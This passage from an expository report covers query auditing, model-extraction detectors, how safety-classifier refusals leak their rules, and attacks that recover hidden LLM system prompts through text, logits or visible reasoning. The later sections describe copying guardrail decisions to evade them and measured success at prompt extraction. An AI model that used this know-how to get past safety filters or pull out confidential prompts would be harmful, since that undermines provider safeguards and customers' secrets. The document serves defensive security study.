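A query history that passes the row-space test can still reveal every value if the possible values are restricted. Shmatikov gives an example with four unknowns, each of which could represent whether a different patient has a disease (1 for yes, 0 for no).

| Patients counted | Number with the disease |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |

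The linear test misses a leak here because no combination of the three rows isolates one patient. If the unknowns could be any real numbers, the values 0, 0, 1, 1 would fit the answers, and so would 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0. But each patient either has the disease or doesn't, so every value must be 0 or 1. The last two counts show that patients 1 and 2 have the same status, since each has the opposite status to patient 3. If both had the disease, the first count would be at least 2. So neither has it, and patients 3 and 4 do.

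Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in 2003 that auditing sums over 0/1 data is hard in general. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, restate the problem. Given n unknowns, each 0 or 1, and a list of sums over subsets of them, the auditor must decide whether at least one unknown has the same value in every solution. This problem is coNP-complete. A history is safe if, for each record, there are two possible databases that fit all the answers but disagree about that record. Checking a given set of such databases is easy, but no known algorithm finds them efficiently in every case.

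Jonsson and Krokhin show that the problem stays coNP-complete when every query covers three records and every answer is 1. Their version asks about one given record and counts contradictory answers as a compromise, although a truthful owner never gives any. They also show that detecting when a record has been narrowed down to a few values can be harder than detecting when it has been fully exposed. For some types of query, an auditor can efficiently detect that the answers leave one possible value, but detecting that they leave at most two is coNP-complete.

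A history of queries is easy to audit if they all ask for maxima. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the larger of values 1 and 2 is 9, and the larger of values 1 and 3 is 4. Value 1 can't exceed 4, so value 2 must be 9. Kleinberg and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general test. For each record, the auditor finds the query with the smallest maximum among those that cover it. The answers reveal a record's value exactly when one of these queries gives the smallest maximum for that record and for no other.

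Chin proved in 1986 that mixing sums and maxima makes auditing hard again, even for arbitrary real numbers. If two values have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, one of them is 1 and the other is 0. A user who gets these answers for many pairs knows that every value in them is either 0 or 1, so the auditor faces the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues proved hard.

These are worst-case results, and many real histories may be easy to audit. An owner can also settle for a fast test that may block harmless queries. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a set of sums over yes-or-no values is safe if every record can be paired with one that has the opposite value and appears in exactly the same queries, because swapping the two values would leave every answer unchanged. No two patients in the disease example appear in the same counts, so this test would have stopped the leak.

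### Accounts that pool their answers

Auditing each user separately misses leaks that arise when users share answers. Suppose one account gets the total for students 1 and 2 and the total for students 1 and 3, while another account gets the total for students 2 and 3. No student's score can be worked out from either account's answers alone, but all three scores can be worked out from the combined answers. The two accounts might belong to the same person. Adam and Wortmann questioned whether auditing could work in practice, partly because they saw no feasible way to account for collusion, but they thought it was too early to give up on the method.

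The owner could treat all users as one and audit a single global history. This would prevent collusion, but honest users would have to share a limited supply of answers. A database of L records can release at most L − 1 independent sums without exposing anyone, however many people use it, so the first few analysts could use up the supply. Someone whose first question is refused could also infer that other people have been asking about the same records.

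A global history also has to link everyone's queries, which may themselves be sensitive. A hospital researcher's queries show what she is investigating, and a prompt to a language model can contain a customer's confidential documents.

### Estimating how much of a model a user has learned

The owner of a neural network has no general equivalent of the row-space test, so researchers have tried to estimate how much users could have learned. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, built a monitor for decision trees, a simpler kind of model. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above a threshold. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which gives the classification.

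The monitor trains its own tree on one user's queries and the answers to them, as an attacker might. It then measures how well this tree sorts a set of examples supplied by the owner. The measure is information gain:

gain = H(S) − Σ (|S_l| / |S|) × H(S_l)

Here S is the set of examples, S_l is the group that reaches leaf l, and H is entropy, which measures how mixed the classes in a group are. Entropy is 0 for a group with only one class and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. The user's "extraction status" is the gain of the monitor's tree as a percentage of the original tree's gain.

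For example, the original tree might perfectly separate four approved loan applications from four rejected ones, for a gain of 1 bit. The monitor's tree sorts them into two groups of four, each with three applications of one kind and one of the other. Each group has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the gain is 0.19 bits and the extraction status is 19%. But the monitor's tree classifies six of the eight applications correctly, so a low status doesn't always mean that the user has a poor copy.

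Kesarwani and colleagues also designed a method that uses fewer resources and doesn't store every query. For each leaf of the original tree, the monitor records the lowest and highest values that the user has tried for each input. These ranges form a box, and the monitor compares the sizes of these boxes with the sizes of the regions that the original tree assigns to each class. The method works only for numerical inputs.

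The monitor looks for collusion by combining the histories of several users. Checking every group of five among ten users would take 252 trials. The researchers instead start with the user who has learned the most and repeatedly add the user who increases the combined estimate the most, which takes 40 trials. In one test, ten simulated attackers sent 1,000 queries each. The estimate was 28% for one attacker, 51% for three and 69% for five. An owner who audited each account separately with a warning threshold of 50% would have received no warning.

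The estimates were approximate. The information-gain method's estimates were too high at first against an attack designed for decision trees, because the monitor used information that the attack ignored. The box method followed the accuracy of the stolen copy more closely. All the users in these experiments were attackers, so the results don't show how often a busy honest customer would trigger a warning.

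*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compares attackers with honest users. The model's owner trains several models on the original training data and has them vote on each query. A close vote counts as a larger leak than a clear consensus. The system stores only each user's total leakage, far less than a database auditor has to keep. Across four datasets and eight attacks, the attackers' totals grew up to seven times as fast as those of honest users.

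The system makes a user's computer solve a puzzle before the user can read an answer, but doesn't block anyone. The puzzle gets harder as the total rises. This increased the computing effort by up to 100 times for attackers and at most doubled it for honest users, without making the answers less accurate.

However, the vote measures what an answer reveals about the training data, which is only a proxy for what it reveals about the model. The honest users in the tests sent random examples of the kind of data the model was built for, and real customers may be less predictable. The system also has to identify which queries come from the same user, so it doesn't solve the problem of collusion.

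### Detecting unusual queries

Other defences look for suspicious patterns without estimating what a user has learned. Adam and Wortmann describe an early version that McLeish proposed for databases in 1983. The auditor would keep a trail of each user's queries and flag anyone whose mix of specific and general conditions was close to the mix most likely to compromise the database. McLeish's study was preliminary and didn't address the time or storage required.

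PRADA, a detector that Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, applies a similar idea to machine learning models. It examines the distances between a user's queries, on the assumption that honest users' queries produce a normal distribution, or bell curve. They reported that it detected all earlier extraction attacks with no false alarms. But Dziedzic and colleagues write that it doesn't generalise to some other attacks, which don't fit its assumptions. VarDetect, a detector from 2021, relies instead on the owner being able to collect outliers that represent attacks and differ clearly from normal queries. Success against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that either detector would catch a new one.

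False alarms are a further problem. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al., 2023) derives upper bounds on detection rates for defences that keep past queries, and analyses how detection trades off against false alarms. The paper studies attempts to fool a model, not to copy it, but a detector of extraction also has to tell attackers from honest customers. Attackers are probably rare, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more honest customers than attackers. If a service has a million accounts and 100 belong to attackers, a detector that catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would flag 95 attackers and about 10,000 honest customers.

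### A limit on efficient detection

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) asked whether any detector of this kind could offer a guarantee. The paper covers "observational" defences, which try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. A defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse engineering the model.

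A defence that was both complete and sound would be provably secure if the model is hard to learn from ordinary examples. Roughly, the defence would limit an attacker to the kinds of queries that honest clients send. Anyone who could copy the model from those queries could also learn it from ordinary examples, which contradicts the assumption. The formal argument uses PAC learning, the standard theory of learning approximately correct rules from random examples, and assumes that the learning problem is hard on average, not just in the worst case.

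Karchmer's main result concerns models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute, meaning one whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. If the subexponential Learning Parity with Noise assumption is true, no efficient observational defence for such a model can be sound while satisfying a basic form of completeness.

That assumption is about how hard it is to recover a hidden string of bits from clues. From each clue, a solver learns whether the sum of some of the bits is odd or even, but a fraction of the clues are wrong. If every clue were right, the solver could find the string by adding and subtracting clues, much as the row-space test does with rows. When some are wrong, the errors build up each time the solver combines clues. The assumption is that even algorithms that take far longer than polynomial time, though less than exponential time, cannot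 solve the problem.

Under this assumption, Karchmer proved that some extraction attacks get past every efficient defence of this type. The attacks don't depend on how a particular defence works, so keeping the detector's design secret wouldn't restore soundness.

The theorem applies to models that small decision trees can compute, and it describes how difficulty grows with size, not how hard it would be to attack a particular system. It therefore doesn't show that anyone can copy a commercial language model unnoticed. It also doesn't rule out defences that do more than watch queries, such as altering the answers or making them more expensive. An owner could give up completeness and cap every account's queries, honest or not, which would make a detector unnecessary as long as accounts didn't pool their answers.

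## Refusals and the reconstruction of safety classifiers

An online auditor refuses any query whose answer would expose a secret, but the refusal can expose the secret too. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim identified this problem in 2005. Suppose a database holds five different numbers, and a user learns that the largest is 10. The user then asks for the largest of the first four. If the answer were 8, the user would know that the fifth number is 10. If the answer were 10, the user would know that one of the first four is 10, but not which one. An auditor that refuses only when the answer would expose the fifth number therefore refuses only when that number is 10, so a user who knows the auditor's rule can work out the number from the refusal.

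A user could repeat this across a large database by splitting it into groups of three records and asking for the maximum of each group, then the maximum of its first two records. If the values are in random order, the auditor refuses about a third of the second questions. Each refusal exposes one of the three records in its group, so the user learns about a ninth of the database. Kenthapadi pointed out in the PhD thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that earlier researchers had overlooked this problem, and that an attacker could use some of their auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

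Shmatikov gives two more examples, both from Nissim. In one, a user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest. The answer would expose a number only if all three are 5, so a refusal reveals all of them.

The other example combines a refusal with a later answer. All values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor tries to stop users from narrowing any value to a range one unit wide. It refuses to give the sum of values 1 and 2, which reveals that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. It then reports that values 2 and 3 add up to 50. Value 2 therefore can't be 99 or more, so values 1 and 2 are at most 1, and value 3 is between 49 and 50. The auditor allows the second query because it keeps no record of what its refusal revealed.

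### Simulatable auditing and its cost

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to refuse a question using only that question and the earlier questions and answers. The user already knows all of these, so they could run the same procedure and predict every refusal. A refusal therefore reveals nothing new about the data.

In the example with five numbers, a simulatable auditor checks whether the new answer would expose a number in at least one database that fits the earlier answers. The answer would expose the fifth number if that number were 10, so the auditor refuses whatever the fifth number is. If each number is equally likely to be the largest, the answer would have been harmless four times out of five.

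For sums of arbitrary real numbers, the row-space test is already simulatable because it depends only on which records each query covers. It refuses the total for students 2 and 3 whatever their scores are. Yes-or-no data are much harder to handle because, as Shmatikov points out, any count can reveal everyone's value. For example, a count of 2 for two patients means that both have the disease. A simulatable auditor that had to prevent every exact disclosure would therefore refuse every count, including the first.

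Kenthapadi also introduced a probabilistic definition of compromise to overcome limitations of the existing one. It allows an answer if the answer doesn't greatly change the probability that a value lies in any small range. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) describes an auditor that calculates what each refusal reveals and accounts for it in later audits. This could allow more answers than simulatable auditing, which prevents refusals from revealing any information, even when a little would be harmless.

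### A classifier's decisions are answers

A safety classifier can't be simulatable while its rule stays secret. It applies the rule to the user's own text, so a user who could predict every refusal would in effect know the rule. Each visible decision therefore reveals something about the rule, whether the classifier blocks the request or allows it. A database owner can make refusals uninformative by refusing more often, but a classifier has to treat harmful and harmless requests differently to be useful.

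A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less. If a classifier blocks one in a thousand ordinary requests, each decision carries about 0.011 bits on average, because the user can nearly always guess the result. Decisions on borderline requests are harder to guess and so reveal more.

In 2016, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues noted in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that some classifiers, such as spam and fraud filters, depend on secrecy, because someone who learns how a filter works can often evade it.

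### Scores and yes-or-no decisions

Tramèr and colleagues also showed how much a score can add to a decision. They studied several kinds of model, including logistic regression, which computes a probability p from a list of d input numbers x:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w · x + β))]

Here w is a list of d weights and β is a constant. Rearranging the formula gives

ln[p / (1 − p)] = w · x + β

The user knows x and p, so each score gives a linear equation in the d + 1 unknown parameters. In general, d + 1 scores are enough to solve for all of them.

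A toy spam filter counts the links and exclamation marks in a message, multiplies the counts by weights of 2 and 1, and adds a constant of −3. It blocks the message if p is at least 0.5.

| Links | Exclamation marks | Score p | ln[p / (1 − p)] | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.047 | −3 | Allow |
| 1 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | Allow |
| 0 | 1 | 0.119 | −2 | Allow |

The top row shows that the constant is −3. Subtracting it from the other two results gives the weights, 2 and 1. The three decisions show only that the constant is negative and that adding either weight to it still gives a negative number. Infinitely many filters fit these inequalities, including one with weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −2. Further decisions would rule out many of them, but could never reveal the overall scale of the weights and constant, because doubling all three leaves every decision the same.

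Tramèr and colleagues tested their methods on models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied two logistic regression models hosted by Amazon, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Without scores, their attacks still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Hiding the scores made copying harder but did not prevent it, as with hiding logprobs for language models.

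Neither result carries over to a large neural classifier. The effect of a weight in one layer depends on the weights in others, so each score gives a complicated nonlinear equation in what may be billions of unknowns, and many sets of weights behave identically. The user also doesn't see the numbers that the hidden layers compute from the text. Decisions reveal less than they do for logistic regression, where the boundary between "allow" and "block" is flat and finding part of it helps to locate the rest. A neural network's boundary can bend differently in different places, so decisions about one topic may reveal little about another.

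An attacker can imitate a classifier's decisions without having its weights. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, trained a low-cost surrogate that largely matched the visible decisions of safety filters in three commercial systems. This is evidence only that the surrogate copied the filters' decisions, not their internal workings, but copying the decisions may be enough for someone who wants to evade a classifier.

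### What to tell a refused user

A provider that hides its classifier's scores still has to decide how much to explain when it blocks a reply. According to Anthropic's documentation, its API in September 2025 marked a blocked reply as a refusal and included no further message. A more recent version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says the API also returns a category and an explanation. Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), a third-party summary, lists four categories: cyber, biology, development of competing models, and attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning.

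Four categories give a reply five possible outcomes instead of two, which raises the maximum information per request from 1 bit to about 2.3. A score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, could carry up to 6.7 bits. The written explanation could also reveal more if its wording depends on the request.

The category usually reveals much less than the maximum, because the user can often guess it. A virologist who asks about a virus learns little about the classifier's boundary from the label "biology". The label may still be useful, because it shows that the subject triggered the block, and the virologist can then try the fallback model that Anthropic's documentation recommends. According to Spokes Wiki, even harmless work in these areas can trigger the classifiers. Telling the virologist which phrase caused the block, or how close the decision was, would help more but would also reveal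 much more about the rule.

An experiment with 599 people suggests that even a general reason for a refusal can help. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed each participant 18 exchanges with an AI system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Some participants saw only a statement that the system was unable to answer. Others also saw a reason, either that the system had too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. The reasons made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones.

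These refusals were due to missing knowledge, so the results may not apply to safety refusals, which can feel like an accusation. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of how much a refusal harms someone who needs the answer for work. Still, the reasons given in the experiment were about as general as Anthropic's categories, so the results support giving users a category. The results for frequent refusals suggest that explanations can't make up for a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests.

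### Limits on near-identical requests

When a classifier allows one request and refuses an almost identical one, part of its decision boundary lies between them. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose income exceeds a secret cutoff between $0 and $102,400. Someone who submits test applications, each with an income at the midpoint of the remaining range, can narrow the cutoff to a $100 range in ten decisions. If the lender allowed only three such applications, the range would still be $12,800 wide. Limiting near-identical requests to a text classifier similarly restricts how precisely a user can locate the boundary around any one request, although the classifier has no single cutoff.

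This limit has the same drawbacks as an overlap restriction, including its weakness against users with several accounts. Similarity is also harder to measure in text than in query sets, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it.

The limit would also affect honest users, who may naturally reword a request and try again after an unexplained refusal. If the refusal gave a category, they would know that the subject caused the block and have less reason to try other wordings. This could reduce their near-identical requests and make a strict limit less harmful to them. I have found no study that measures this effect.

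### Noise for suspicious accounts

A provider can also make the scores less accurate for accounts that it suspects of copying a model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, designed a system that adds random noise to the logits of flagged accounts and leaves everyone else's answers unchanged. For a classifier with two possible outcomes, the probability that the noise leaves a decision unchanged is

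Φ(g / (√2 σ))

where g is the gap between the two logits, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 1, a decision with a gap of 3 survives 98% of the time, and one with a gap of 0.5 survives only 64% of the time. The noise therefore changes borderline decisions most often.

Noise that barely affects one model can ruin another because models produce logits on different scales. Caliber corrects for this by dividing the noise variance by the square of the median gap between the model's top two logits. It then fits a curve relating the scaled noise to accuracy, so the provider can choose a target accuracy and calculate the noise required. Across eight language models answering multiple-choice questions, the average error relative to the target was 1.4%.

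Wang and colleagues tested how noise affects copying, using a model that sorts small images into 100 categories. They trained three copies on the model's scores at each noise level.

| Share of original accuracy kept | Accuracy of the original's answers | Accuracy of the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no noise) | 64.0% | 59.7–61.0% |
| 95% | 60.7% | 57.8–60.2% |
| 85% | 54.3% | 54.2–56.3% |
| 75% | 47.2% | 49.3–51.5% |

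Mild noise made little difference to the copies. The strongest noise made them about ten points less accurate, but they were still more accurate than the noisy answers they were trained on, because training on many different inputs averages out some of the noise.

An attacker can also average out the noise by repeating a query, if the system draws new noise each time. In a separate run at the 75% setting, a copy trained on one answer per image reached 50.0% accuracy, while one trained on the average of 16 answers per image reached 60.4%, almost the same as the 60.5% reached without noise. Wang and colleagues prevented this by always using the same noise for the same input, which held the copy to 50.3% even with 16 repeats. Slightly different inputs still receive different noise, so the defence works better alongside a limit on near-identical requests. The researchers proved a minimum effort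 for removing the noise from a single input, but they have no such guarantee for copying a whole model.

Caliber is better suited to an API that returns scores than to one that returns only decisions. Small amounts of noise can distort a score without changing the decision, but when users see only decisions, noise has no effect unless it changes some of them. Changing a safety classifier's decisions would mean blocking harmless requests or allowing harmful ones. Wang and colleagues advise providers not to use the method in safety-critical deployments. A provider could add noise to the scores it displays and still enforce the original decisions, but those decisions would still reveal information about the classifier's rule.

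Flagging also affects honest users, who may far outnumber the attackers among flagged accounts. Caliber would give flagged users worse answers without banning them, and Wang and colleagues argue that this lets a provider flag accounts more readily. They also recommend an appeals process and checks on whether the detector treats some groups unfairly. But the noisy answers are meant to look plausible, so a customer who would notice a refusal might never realise there is anything to appeal.

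An appeals process could also give refused users more detail than an API safely can. Automated explanations have to be brief and general because they go out with every refusal, and an attacker could combine many small disclosures. A reviewer who handles a few appeals from identified customers can explain a particular decision more fully, as long as an attacker can't file thousands of appeals.

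## System prompts

A system prompt sits in the same stream of text as the user's questions, and the model processes it before writing each reply. The prompt therefore shapes every answer, and the model may also simply repeat it. A safety classifier, by contrast, is a separate program that users learn about only through its decisions.

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) studied 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 companies. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Overall, about 58% of the words explained how to use tools, such as web search, and only about 5% dealt with safety. These shares are rough, because the simple program that sorted the passages got only 35 out of 48 right in a check. Nobody can confirm that the leaked prompts are complete or genuine. Still, the collection suggests that a leaked prompt reveals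 more about how a product works than about what it refuses to do.

### Questions without a fixed meaning

Controls on databases work because a query has a fixed meaning. "The total pay of all women" covers the same records whoever asks, so an auditor can count them, compare them with earlier query sets or write them as a row of zeros and ones. A request in plain language has no fixed meaning. A customer who asks the bank's assistant what it can help with probably just wants help, and a truthful answer paraphrases part of the system prompt. Someone studying the prompt could ask the same question, so no rule about the form of a question can allow one of them and block the other.

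A system prompt affects answers on every subject, so banning questions about the prompt wouldn't keep its rules secret. A customer who reads a dozen replies about mortgages may notice that the assistant never names a competitor and always ends with a phone number. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a nonprofit that lists common software security risks, warns that attackers can almost certainly work out many of a prompt's rules this way, without seeing its wording.

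Developers often rely on instructions to the model to keep the system prompt secret. Patsakis and colleagues found at least one defence against manipulation in the prompts of 35 of the 62 companies, and most of the 35 relied only on an instruction not to disclose the prompt. Whether the model follows that instruction also depends on the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to give priority to the most trusted instructions among those from system messages, developers, users and web pages. Such training can make a model more likely to protect its prompt, but can't guarantee it.

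The leaked prompts can't show how often a non-disclosure instruction works, because the collection leaves out prompts that never leaked. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test instead in *Just Ask*. They gave four models system prompts they already knew, tried to recover them, and scored how closely the recovered text matched the original in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Model | No defence | Instruction not to reveal the prompt | Fuller defence |
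|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced the average score by 6%. The fuller defence, which described known types of attack and how to respond to them, reduced it by 18%. The scores don't measure what share of a prompt leaked. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) left a similar measure out of its results because it tends to be very high. The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the scores.

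Zheng, Wu and colleagues also report success on all 41 commercial models they tried, but this is weaker evidence. They rarely had the original prompt to compare with, so they counted an attempt as successful if repeated tries produced similar text. However, a model can be consistently wrong. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. xAI publishes the system prompt for its model Grok, so they could compare the recovered version with the original, and it scored 0.89.

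### A minimum number of queries

A language model's reply is not a known function of the system prompt, which breaks an assumption of the database theory, so the row-space test has no counterpart here. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) shows that information theory can still give a minimum number of queries.

Suppose that K prompts are equally likely, and that each reply adds at most I bits of information about which one is real. I has to cover everything the user observes, including logprobs and any timing differences from cached prompts. If the user's final guess is wrong with probability e, a result called Fano's inequality gives the minimum number of queries, N:

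N ≥ [(1 − e) × log2(K) − 1] / I

Identifying one of K equally likely prompts takes log2(K) bits, and N replies supply at most N × I bits. A user who accepts a wrong guess in a fraction e of cases needs fewer bits. The uncertainty remaining after the guess is at most one bit about whether it is right, plus e × log2(K) bits about the true prompt when it is wrong. Subtracting both terms from log2(K) gives the numerator of the formula.

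For example, suppose the bank's prompt contains 40 instructions, each with eight equally likely wordings. There are 8^40, or 2^120, possible prompts, so log2(K) is 120. With an error rate of 5%, the user needs at least 0.95 × 120 − 1 = 113 bits.

| Most that one reply can reveal | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 1,130 |
| 1 bit | 113 |
| 2 bits | 57 |
| 120 bits (the whole prompt) | 1 |

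The bank can't easily determine I. If the assistant could answer only "yes" or "no", the bank could be sure that no reply revealed more than one bit. But a reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 3,300 bits, far more than the whole prompt contains. Most replies reveal much less, but the bank can't rule out one that repeats the whole prompt. For an ordinary chatbot, the formula therefore shows how leakage affects the number of queries but doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

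The minimum number of queries also depends on what counts as success. If the eight wordings of each instruction express only two meanings, someone who wants just the meaning has to distinguish 2^40 prompts instead of 2^120. At two bits per reply, the minimum falls from 57 queries to 19. *PTP* (2026), a study of prompt recovery, sets the looser goal of finding any prompt that would produce the observed response. Any member of the identified set meets that goal, and the set can be enormous when the response is short.

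### Testing the general theorem

Kaneko and Baldwin also state a simpler theorem, which they apply to secrets of any kind:

N ≥ log2(1/e) / I

This bound can't be right for a yes-or-no secret. Suppose the bank uses one of two equally likely prompts, and a single reply reveals without error which one it is. The reply carries one bit, so I = 1, and one query is enough. But for an error rate of 1%, the theorem requires at least log2(100), or about 6.6, queries, and this number grows without limit as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

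The mistake is in the last step of the proof. In the earlier steps, the remaining uncertainty is at least H − N × I, where H is the secret's initial uncertainty, and less than log2(1/e). N × I must therefore be greater than H − log2(1/e), but the proof's conclusion is that it is at least log2(1/e).

The formula for K prompts doesn't depend on this step, so it still holds. Kaneko and Baldwin derive it by assuming that the replies are independent of one another given the secret, which may not be true when a user chooses each question based on earlier answers. But the assumption isn't necessary if I limits how much any reply can add to the earlier ones. When K is large, the simpler theorem also gives a valid minimum, but a very weak one. In the bank example with two bits per reply, its minimum is three queries instead of 57.

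### What visible reasoning and logits add

Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments are more useful than their general theorem. They report testing system prompts on five open-weight models, three from OLMo 2 and two from Llama 4, but their results chart lists two more. They tested 1,000 system prompts in each of five runs and allowed up to 2,000 queries per attack. An attack succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

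Kaneko and Baldwin compared four settings, in which the attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with logits, the answer with the model's reasoning, or all three. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, showing either logits or reasoning reduced the number of queries needed, and showing both reduced it by roughly a factor of ten. They give no separate totals for system prompts. Across the whole study, which included two other kinds of attack, attackers needed about a thousand queries with the answer alone, about a hundred when logits were added, and a few dozen when the reasoning was revealed. This overall drop is larger than the factor of ten for adaptive attacks, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

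The number of queries was also almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage per query. This doesn't show that the general theorem holds, because the formula for K prompts predicts the same relationship. It isn't a direct test of that formula either, because the researchers estimated how much each reply revealed about whether the attack would succeed, not about which prompt the model had.

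Visible reasoning probably helps attackers extract system prompts, because a model may restate its instructions while deciding how to follow them. Companies that hide reasoning text and logprobs therefore protect their customers' system prompts to some extent. Making the output less random also helps protect them. When Kaneko and Baldwin lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, each reply leaked less and attacks took more queries.

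### Recovering a prompt from probabilities

A model's token probabilities depend on all the preceding text, including a hidden system prompt, so they may reveal the prompt even if the model never outputs it. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this dependence by replacing one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages. The probabilities still differed slightly many words later, and much of the difference was among unlikely tokens.

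A second model, trained to reconstruct a prompt from all 32,000 probabilities that Llama 2 gave for the next token, recovered 27% of test prompts exactly from the base version and 23% from the chat version. When it failed, it often got the prompt's structure right but the names wrong. For example, it turned a question about *Of Mice and Men* into one about *The Catcher in the Rye*.

The method worked poorly unless almost the whole list of probabilities was visible. A top-20 rule would therefore be a strong defence against it, as long as users couldn't recover the hidden values with a logit bias. Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return only text, generated at temperature 0. But a 2024 method by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used only text and recovered almost as many prompts from the chat version, so hiding probabilities protects prompts less than it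 seemed to.

Nazir and colleagues improved on both methods by using the low rank of a model's outputs, which lets a few thousand logprobs represent the full list. This made it practical to use many positions in a reply, which helps because some parts of a prompt affect the output only later in the reply.

The table shows how often each method recovered a prompt exactly from Llama 2 Chat.

| Method | What it needs | General instructions | Code prompts | Chat prompts |
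|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | All probabilities at one position | 23% | 8% | 7% |
| Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov | Text only | 21% | 17% | 1% |
| Nazir and colleagues | About 4,200 logprobs at each of 64 positions | 51% | 60% | 13% |

With the same settings, the share of code prompts recovered exactly fell from 57% for Llama 2 Chat to 22% for the newer Llama 3 Instruct, perhaps because Llama 3's later training was more robust.

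System prompts were even harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues' method scored 89 out of 100 for general instructions, but only 38 and 34 for two collections of system prompts, on a measure of shared tokens that ignores their order. The text-only method scored 25 and 32, so using probabilities added almost nothing for the second collection. Extra training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. The researchers think system prompts are harder to recover because developers train models not to reveal them. Length may also matter, since Morris and colleagues limited their texts to 64 tokens and many commercial system prompts are thousands of words long.

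*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes another method that uses only text, but the attacker must have the model's weights. This is realistic for a service built on an open model such as Qwen or DeepSeek, but not for one built on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Those two models also return no logprobs, so a system prompt would probably leak mainly through the text of their replies.

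### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

Since no known defence fully protects a system prompt, developers should put nothing secret in it. OWASP gives the same advice, adding that a prompt should not serve as a security control. One of its examples is a banking chatbot whose prompt sets a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. If only the model enforces the limit, someone who learns of it may get the model to ignore it. The bank's payment software should enforce it instead, so that knowing the limit doesn't help anyone exceed it. Passwords and access rights likewise belong in systems that the model can't read directly.

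OWASP's 2026 list of risks extends this advice. It now includes "hidden context exposure", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. SecureFlag, a security training company, says this category replaces system prompt leakage and also covers retrieved documents, tool descriptions and anything else an application hides in the model's input. It advises developers to assume users can discover all of this.

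Some providers, including xAI and Anthropic, already publish their system prompts. Anthropic has released dated prompts for its Claude models since July 2024, although they may not be complete. Patsakis and colleagues compared five of them with leaked versions. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. In four of the five pairs, the leaked version contained between 76% and 94% of the five-word sequences in the published one, and in the fifth it contained only 38%. Most of the extra text was about tools. If the leaked versions are genuine, Anthropic publishes most of the rules about Claude's behaviour, which the public has the most reason to examine, and leaves out most of the technical instructions.

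Publishing system prompts also lets outsiders track changes more reliably than leaks do. Anthropic's published prompts for Claude Sonnet changed by an average of 1,319 words per release, counting additions and deletions. A series of leaked Claude prompts appeared to change by more than ten times as much, which Patsakis and colleagues attribute to the leaks being unreliable. Morris and colleagues say that secret prompts also make language models harder to evaluate and regulate.

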